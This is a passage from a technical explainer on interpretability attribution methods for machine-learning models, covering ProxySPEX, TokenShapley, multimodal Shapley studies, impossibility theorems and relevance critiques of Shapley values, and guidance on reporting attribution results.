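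SPEX fails if the interactions aren't sparse, and it needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 elements. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of calls by using another pattern: when a group of elements has a strong effect, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, they took the strongest groups and dropped one member at a time. On average, more than 80% of the resulting groups were also among the strongest.

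Ensembles of decision trees can learn such patterns from relatively little data. ProxySPEX runs the language model on random masks and fits an ensemble in which each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. It then uses a formula to extract the interactions from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. An analyst who wants one score per element can calculate Shapley values from these terms.

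The tests used two to eight times d log₂ d calls:

| Method | Elements per input in the tests | Model calls for about 100 elements |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 166 sentences on average, depending on the dataset | 32 to 256 |
| SPEX | up to about 1,000 words or sentences | about 20,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 60 to 512 words, sentences or image patches | 1,300 to 5,300 |

Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear function fitted with LASSO. The gap widened with more calls, because the linear function stopped improving. On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the calls, but it was only three to five times faster because it also has to fit the trees. With these numbers of calls, SPEX often did no better than the linear function.

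### TokenShapley explains a substitute model

TokenShapley calculates exact Shapley values for every token in a long text, but for a simpler predictor, not for the language model. Xiao and colleagues store each token of the text with a hidden state, a vector that represents the words before it. To explain a token in the answer, they take the hidden state just before that token and find the stored tokens with the most similar hidden states. The predictor then takes a weighted vote among these neighbors to predict the next token, with closer neighbors counting more.

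The value function v(S) is 1 if a vote among the tokens in S selects the token that the language model wrote, and 0 otherwise. An existing algorithm calculates the exact Shapley values of this vote in time that grows with the square of the number of tokens.

The method never runs the language model on a partial text, so its scores describe the model only to the extent that the vote behaves like it. The two can differ because, by definition, a token can contribute positively only if it is identical to the token in the answer. If a match report describes a quarter as "scoreless" and the model answers "zero", then "scoreless" cannot get a positive score, even if the model relied on it.

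Xiao and colleagues report 11% to 23% higher accuracy than earlier methods on two token-level attribution benchmarks. The method may therefore help find the words of an answer in a text, but that is a different task from measuring how the language model would respond without those words.

### Scores for video and text together

In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) used Shapley values to compare how much models rely on video and on text. They gave six models multiple-choice questions about videos and treated each frame and each word as an element. They removed frames by blacking them out and words by replacing them with spaces, then measured the model's raw score for the correct option. The study used 230 questions from four datasets, with 5,000 coalitions for each explanation.

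To score a whole modality (the video, the question or the answer options), Pollard and Wray added up the absolute scores of its elements and divided by the total for all three. They also hid each modality completely and measured the change in accuracy. These are the results for three models on EgoSchema, a set of first-person videos:

| Model | Share: video, question, options | Accuracy | Change with video hidden | Change with question hidden | Change with options hidden |
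|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongVA | 12%, 13%, 75% | 48% | −10 points | −6 points | −30 points |
| LLaVA-Video | 15%, 15%, 70% | 72% | −26 points | +4 points | −58 points |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 30%, 14%, 56% | 70% | −26 points | −6 points | −48 points |

The answer options got most of the credit, and the average video frame got much less than the average word. Pollard and Wray conclude that the models underuse video and that the task largely consists of ruling out wrong options. LLaVA-Video scored 4 points higher on EgoSchema without the question, but that is a difference of only two questions out of 50.

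The accuracy results suggest that video matters more than its share indicates. For LLaVA-Video, the video and the question had equal shares, but removing the video lowered accuracy by 26 points, while removing the question didn't lower it. One possible reason is that the shares use absolute scores, so positive and negative scores don't cancel. Two words with scores of 3 and −3 add 6 to the text's total instead of 0. The low scores for single frames are also weak evidence that the video is underused, since neighboring frames often show the same scene and split the credit for it.

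When Pollard and Wray added more wrong options to each question, the average contribution of video frames and question words rose relative to that of the options. The accuracy tests only partly support this result. With ten extra options, hiding the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 40% on EgoSchema, up from 26%. On LVBench, a set of very long videos, the drop shrank from 20% to 15%.

An analyst who only wants to compare modalities could treat each one as a single element. Computing exact Shapley values would then take eight model calls instead of about 5,000, and the analyst would not need to take absolute values. But the results would not show which frames or words mattered.

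## What may a reader conclude from an attribution score?

Complete scores divide the change in output from the baseline to the explicand among the input's elements. A reader cannot conclude from them that raising an element with a positive score would raise the output, that an element with a score of zero doesn't matter, or that the model is most sensitive to the element with the largest score. People often draw these conclusions, but a single function is a counterexample to all three.

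Suppose a model predicts how much fertilizer increases a field's harvest as f(x) = 4x − x², where x is the amount of fertilizer and the baseline is x = 0. Because x is the only input, every complete attribution method gives it the same score, f(x) − f(0).

| Fertilizer, x | Score | Change in output after adding 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.41 |

At x = 2 the score is highest, and a small change in fertilizer has almost no effect on the harvest. At x = 3 the score is still positive, but more fertilizer would reduce the harvest. At x = 4 the score is zero, although a small change has a larger effect than at the other two points. All three scores are correct comparisons with an unfertilized field, but they should not be used to predict the effect of a small change in x.

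Assuming that an input with a Shapley value near zero has no effect can influence medical decisions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of the rules for who may join a cancer drug trial. The researchers concluded that rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. But a Shapley value is an average, so it can also be near zero when a rule raises the ratio in some combinations of rules and lowers it in others.

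### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of interpreting the scores avoids this problem in general. They model the reader as running a hypothesis test. The reader sees the scores for one explicand and must choose between two descriptions of how the output responds when one element moves by up to δ and the others stay fixed, for example that the output rises with the element or that it falls. The reader may use any rule, including a randomized one.

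The rule is judged by its specificity, the probability of choosing "rises" when the output rises, and its sensitivity, the probability of choosing "falls" when it falls. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. A reader who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, and one who always answers "falls" gets a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1, so the total is 1 in both cases. According to the theorem, no rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method can get a total above 1.

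An attribution method is "linear" in the narrow sense used here if, when a model is a sum of functions that each use one element, it gives each element the score that its own function would get alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear in this sense.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the reader is asking about. If the baselines come from the training data, a single training case outside that range is enough. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior near the explicand with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks can do this, but linear models can't, and a reader can learn from a linear model's scores how its output responds.

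The proof constructs two models that get the same scores but behave differently near the explicand. Suppose there is one element, with a baseline of 0 and an explicand of 1, and the reader wants to know about changes of up to 0.1. Between 0.9 and 1.1, model P outputs x and model Q outputs 2 − x. Below 0.9 we can choose the outputs freely, so we give both models an output of −1 at the baseline and connect the points with straight lines:

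| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Q | −1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |

Model P rises at the explicand and model Q falls, but both get a score of 2. Suppose a reader who sees this score answers "falls" with probability p and "rises" otherwise. The answer is then right for Q with probability p and right for P with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities add up to 1, and considering more models cannot raise the worst-case total.

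The same construction works for any two local behaviors and any score. With more elements, we let the model depend on only one of them, so the others score zero. We can also change the score without changing the local behavior. If P's output at 0 is 3 instead of −1, its score becomes −2, but its outputs between 0.9 and 1.1 stay the same. Single removal isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it also gives both P and Q a score of 2.

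The theorem limits what a reader can infer from Shapley values, which meet both of its requirements. Sarpong and Commey summarize it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

### How often the scores mislead

The theorem is about the worst case, so we can't infer from it how often trained models resemble P and Q. Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average case, with models of the form axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution and the explicand is 1. They state that the score and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of these models.

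For example, let n be 2 and let the baselines be −0.8 and 0.8 with equal probability. The score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which is true of about 31% of the models. But the result as stated is too broad, because a single baseline of 0.9 meets its conditions and the signs then differ for less than 1% of the models. The range of 25% to 50% holds if the baselines average zero. In this family, the score indicates local behavior much more reliably when the baseline is close to the explicand.

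They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and the age of abalone), and three were image collections (MNIST digits, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test cases per network. To find the right answers, they made 20 altered copies of each case, raising and lowering the value of one column or pixel by up to 10% of its range.

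They then used the scores to answer two questions. The first was whether raising the element gave a higher average output than lowering it, which matters to a loan applicant deciding what to change. The second was whether changing the element had an unusually large effect, defined as more variation in output than in 80% of a comparison set. This matters to someone checking whether a network relies on a watermark.

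For almost every dataset and question, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME sometimes did much better. These three methods use only the model's behavior near the input being explained. On images, all five methods were close to guessing.

The results on tabular data are more informative than those on images, because some methods worked on the test questions for tabular data while the complete ones mostly didn't. Completeness can't explain the failures on images, since the plain gradient isn't complete and failed there too. For images, the researchers also tested only ten pixels at a time and estimated the SHAP scores by blocking out groups of pixels.

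### Gradients and direct queries

The plain gradient distinguishes P from Q because their slopes at the explicand are 1 and −1. It depends only on the model's behavior near the explicand, so behavior closer to the baseline can't affect it. For a small enough change in the input, the output changes by roughly the slope times that change. Bilodeau and colleagues use this to show that the gradient can reliably separate flat responses from steep ones, a task on which SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing.

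The model determines how small the change has to be, and the gradient does not show when a change is too large. In the fertilizer example, adding three units at x = 1 lowers the output from 3 to 0, although the slope of 2 at that point suggests a rise of 6.

A reader who wants to know the effect of a particular change can change the input and run the model again. For example, to find out whether half a unit more fertilizer would help at x = 3, we compare f(3.5) = 1.75 with f(3) = 3. This is single removal with the proposed value as the baseline, and it gives the exact answer with one extra model call.

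Questions about a whole range of changes take more calls to the model. Suppose we know that the output never changes by more than 1 for each unit of an element, and we want to know whether raising the element by up to 0.05 could move the output by 0.01. If the output has moved by 0.01 at some point, it has also moved at least slightly everywhere within 0.01 of that point. That covers 40% of the range, so five random tries detect the effect with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If the point is at the far end of the range, only 20% is covered, and we need eleven tries for about the same probability. If the model ignores the element, the output never moves, so there are no false alarms.

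The number of calls grows exponentially with the number of elements that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, with the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 calls for a detection rate above 90%. An analyst also needs a reliable limit on how fast the output can change, which may be hard to get for a large network.

The theorem doesn't apply to questions about the contrast with the baseline, such as comparisons between two forecast runs or two loan applicants. The score of 2 for P and Q correctly measures the rise in output from −1 to 1.

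### Can an irrelevant element get a high score?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a different objection, based on logic, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. A set of elements is sufficient if fixing them at their explicand values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other elements take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any member makes it insufficient. Huang and Marques-Silva call an element relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

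One of their examples is a classifier with three inputs that can each be 0 or 1. If x1 is 1 it outputs x2, and if x1 is 0 it outputs x3. For the explicand (1, 0, 1) the output is 0. Fixing x1 and x2 guarantees this output, and no other minimal set does, so x3 is irrelevant. To calculate Shapley values, they average over removed inputs, treating 0 and 1 as equally likely:

| Inputs kept | none | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1, x2 | x1, x3 | x2, x3 | all |
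|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Adding x3 raises the average by 1/4 when the coalition is empty (weight 1/3) or contains only x2 (weight 1/6), and changes nothing when the coalition contains x1. The score for x3 is therefore 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8, although x3 is irrelevant. The scores for x1 and x2 are −1/4 and −3/8. The opposite error occurs at the explicand (1, 1, 1), where x1 is relevant but scores zero.

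In that example, the irrelevant input has the smallest score in absolute terms. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a decision tree with four inputs in which the irrelevant one has the largest. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of 0-or-1 inputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for any number of inputs from four up, there is a function in which an irrelevant input ranks first. These proofs show that such functions exist, but not how often trained models behave like them.

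Baseline Shapley values have the same problem. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, use a model that outputs 1 if x1 is 1, and 2·x2 otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0) and the explicand is (1, 1):

| Order | Outputs | Change from x1 | Change from x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, x1 | 0, 2, 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Average | | 0 | 1 |

At the explicand, x1 alone guarantees the output, so changing x2 has no effect. Yet x2 gets all the credit under Shapley values. The score of zero for x1 is the average of two effects, 1 and −1, and a reader who saw both would not conclude that x1 is unimportant. Single removal gives −1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

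A defender of Shapley values can reply that relevance and attribution are different questions. In the classifier with three inputs, x3 is irrelevant to this prediction, but it isn't a dummy, because it determines the output whenever x1 is 0. The Shapley value includes cases in which x1 might be 0, and knowing that x3 is 1 raises the expected output in those cases, so the score of 1/8 is correct for that comparison.

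This reply justifies the calculation but not the way people describe it. Huang and Marques-Silva quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that an element with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. A reader could easily take that as a guarantee about the particular prediction being explained. The Baseline Shapley example doesn't use a distribution, so it isn't open to the objection that real inputs are rarely uniformly distributed.

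Létoffé and colleagues also claim that Baseline Shapley is well defined only when every input has two possible values and the baseline differs from the explicand in every input. Their proof shows only that the scores don't depend on the model's outputs for input values found in neither the explicand nor the baseline. That is a limitation if we want to know what guarantees a prediction, but it is reasonable if we want to compare the explicand with a particular baseline.

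The critics later changed their diagnosis. In 2023 they doubted that anyone could correct the definition and still have scores that are quick to compute. In 2024 they concluded that the value function was at fault, not the Shapley value itself, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) repeats this. Their main replacement sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the elements in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 if it doesn't. (For numerical outputs, the prediction only has to stay within a chosen tolerance.) The scores then measure voting power, as in Serrano's parliament, with a coalition winning when it guarantees the prediction:

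| Model and explicand | Earlier scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Three inputs, (1, 0, 1) | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Three inputs, (1, 1, 1) | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

With this value function, an element scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. But the new scores always add up to 1, so they don't show how much the output changed, and they are never negative, so they don't show whether an element raised or lowered it. They are also NP-hard to compute, even for some logical circuits whose earlier scores can be computed in polynomial time. In a photograph, a sufficient set could include most of the image, because nearly any prediction might change if the pixels outside the set could take arbitrary values.

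Létoffé and colleagues also tried a change that needs less computation. They kept the averaging but replaced the model's output with 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, the shap package ranked an irrelevant element above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified version did so for none. The change does not help when the model's own output is already 0 or 1, because the scores keep the same absolute values, including the 1/8 for x3.

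### Do the scores help people make better decisions?

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of Shapley value with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. They reviewed cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, home loans, income and card fraud. They saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Some cases had no explanation, for comparison. Participants decided whether each case was a risk, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The study collected 3,735 reviews.

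The table gives odds ratios for five of the eight versions. A value above 1 means greater odds of a correct decision, higher confidence or a clear explanation. Accuracy and confidence are compared with cases that had no explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation.

| What replaced removed values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
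| Column averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Data values, each column drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Likely values, given the kept ones | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from cases with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight versions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but several clearly raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead to automation bias, in which people rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies.

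The study is less conclusive about accuracy than its summary suggests. For the zero baseline, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5 for the odds ratio. If a participant were right 75% of the time without an explanation, that interval would cover accuracies from about 68% to 82%, so the study could easily miss an improvement of a few percentage points. Most participants were not professionals, and the experiment couldn't show how analysts adapt over months of use.

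The study also compared these ratings with faithfulness tests and other standard measures. The zero baseline did best of the eight on the deletion test, but participants found its explanations the least clear. The version based on cases with chosen outputs did best on the insertion test, but participants also found it confusing. Explanations that concentrated on a few elements, which designers often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence. A good test result is therefore little evidence that an explanation will help its reader.

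### What a report has to state

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, so a chart of scores means little unless its author states those assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Their ten-item reporting checklist is based on five choices: the value function, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input being explained, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. Few methods involve all five choices. For example, the path matters for Integrated Gradients, but single removal doesn't use one.

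For removal methods, the necessary information fits in a short table. Here it is for the diabetes patient whose predicted disease progression was 200:

| What to state | Example | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Elements | Ten table columns | Grouping elements differently can change their scores |
| Output and its scale | Predicted progression, in points | Probabilities and log-odds can give different rankings |
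| Baseline and its output | The average patient, 154 | An element that matches the baseline scores zero |
| Treatment of removed values | The baseline's values replace them | Averaging over likely values can credit columns the model never uses |
| Scoring rule | Shapley value | Single-removal scores may not add up to 46 |
| Calculation error | None, exact calculation | Small differences between estimates may be noise |

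Huang and Marques-Silva compared the shap package's rankings with exact ones for 3,200 predictions from small decision trees. The two rankings agreed completely for only 113 predictions. A single pair in the wrong order counted as a disagreement, however close the two scores were, so the result is mainly a reason not to trust the order of nearly equal scores.

If the report then gives body mass index a score of 20, a reader can conclude that, under this rule, body mass index accounts for 20 of the 46 points by which this prediction exceeds the average patient's. A slightly lower body mass index would lower the prediction here, because the model is linear and the coefficient is positive. For a neural network, the reader would have to run the model again with the lower value, because the effect depends on how the model behaves near this patient.
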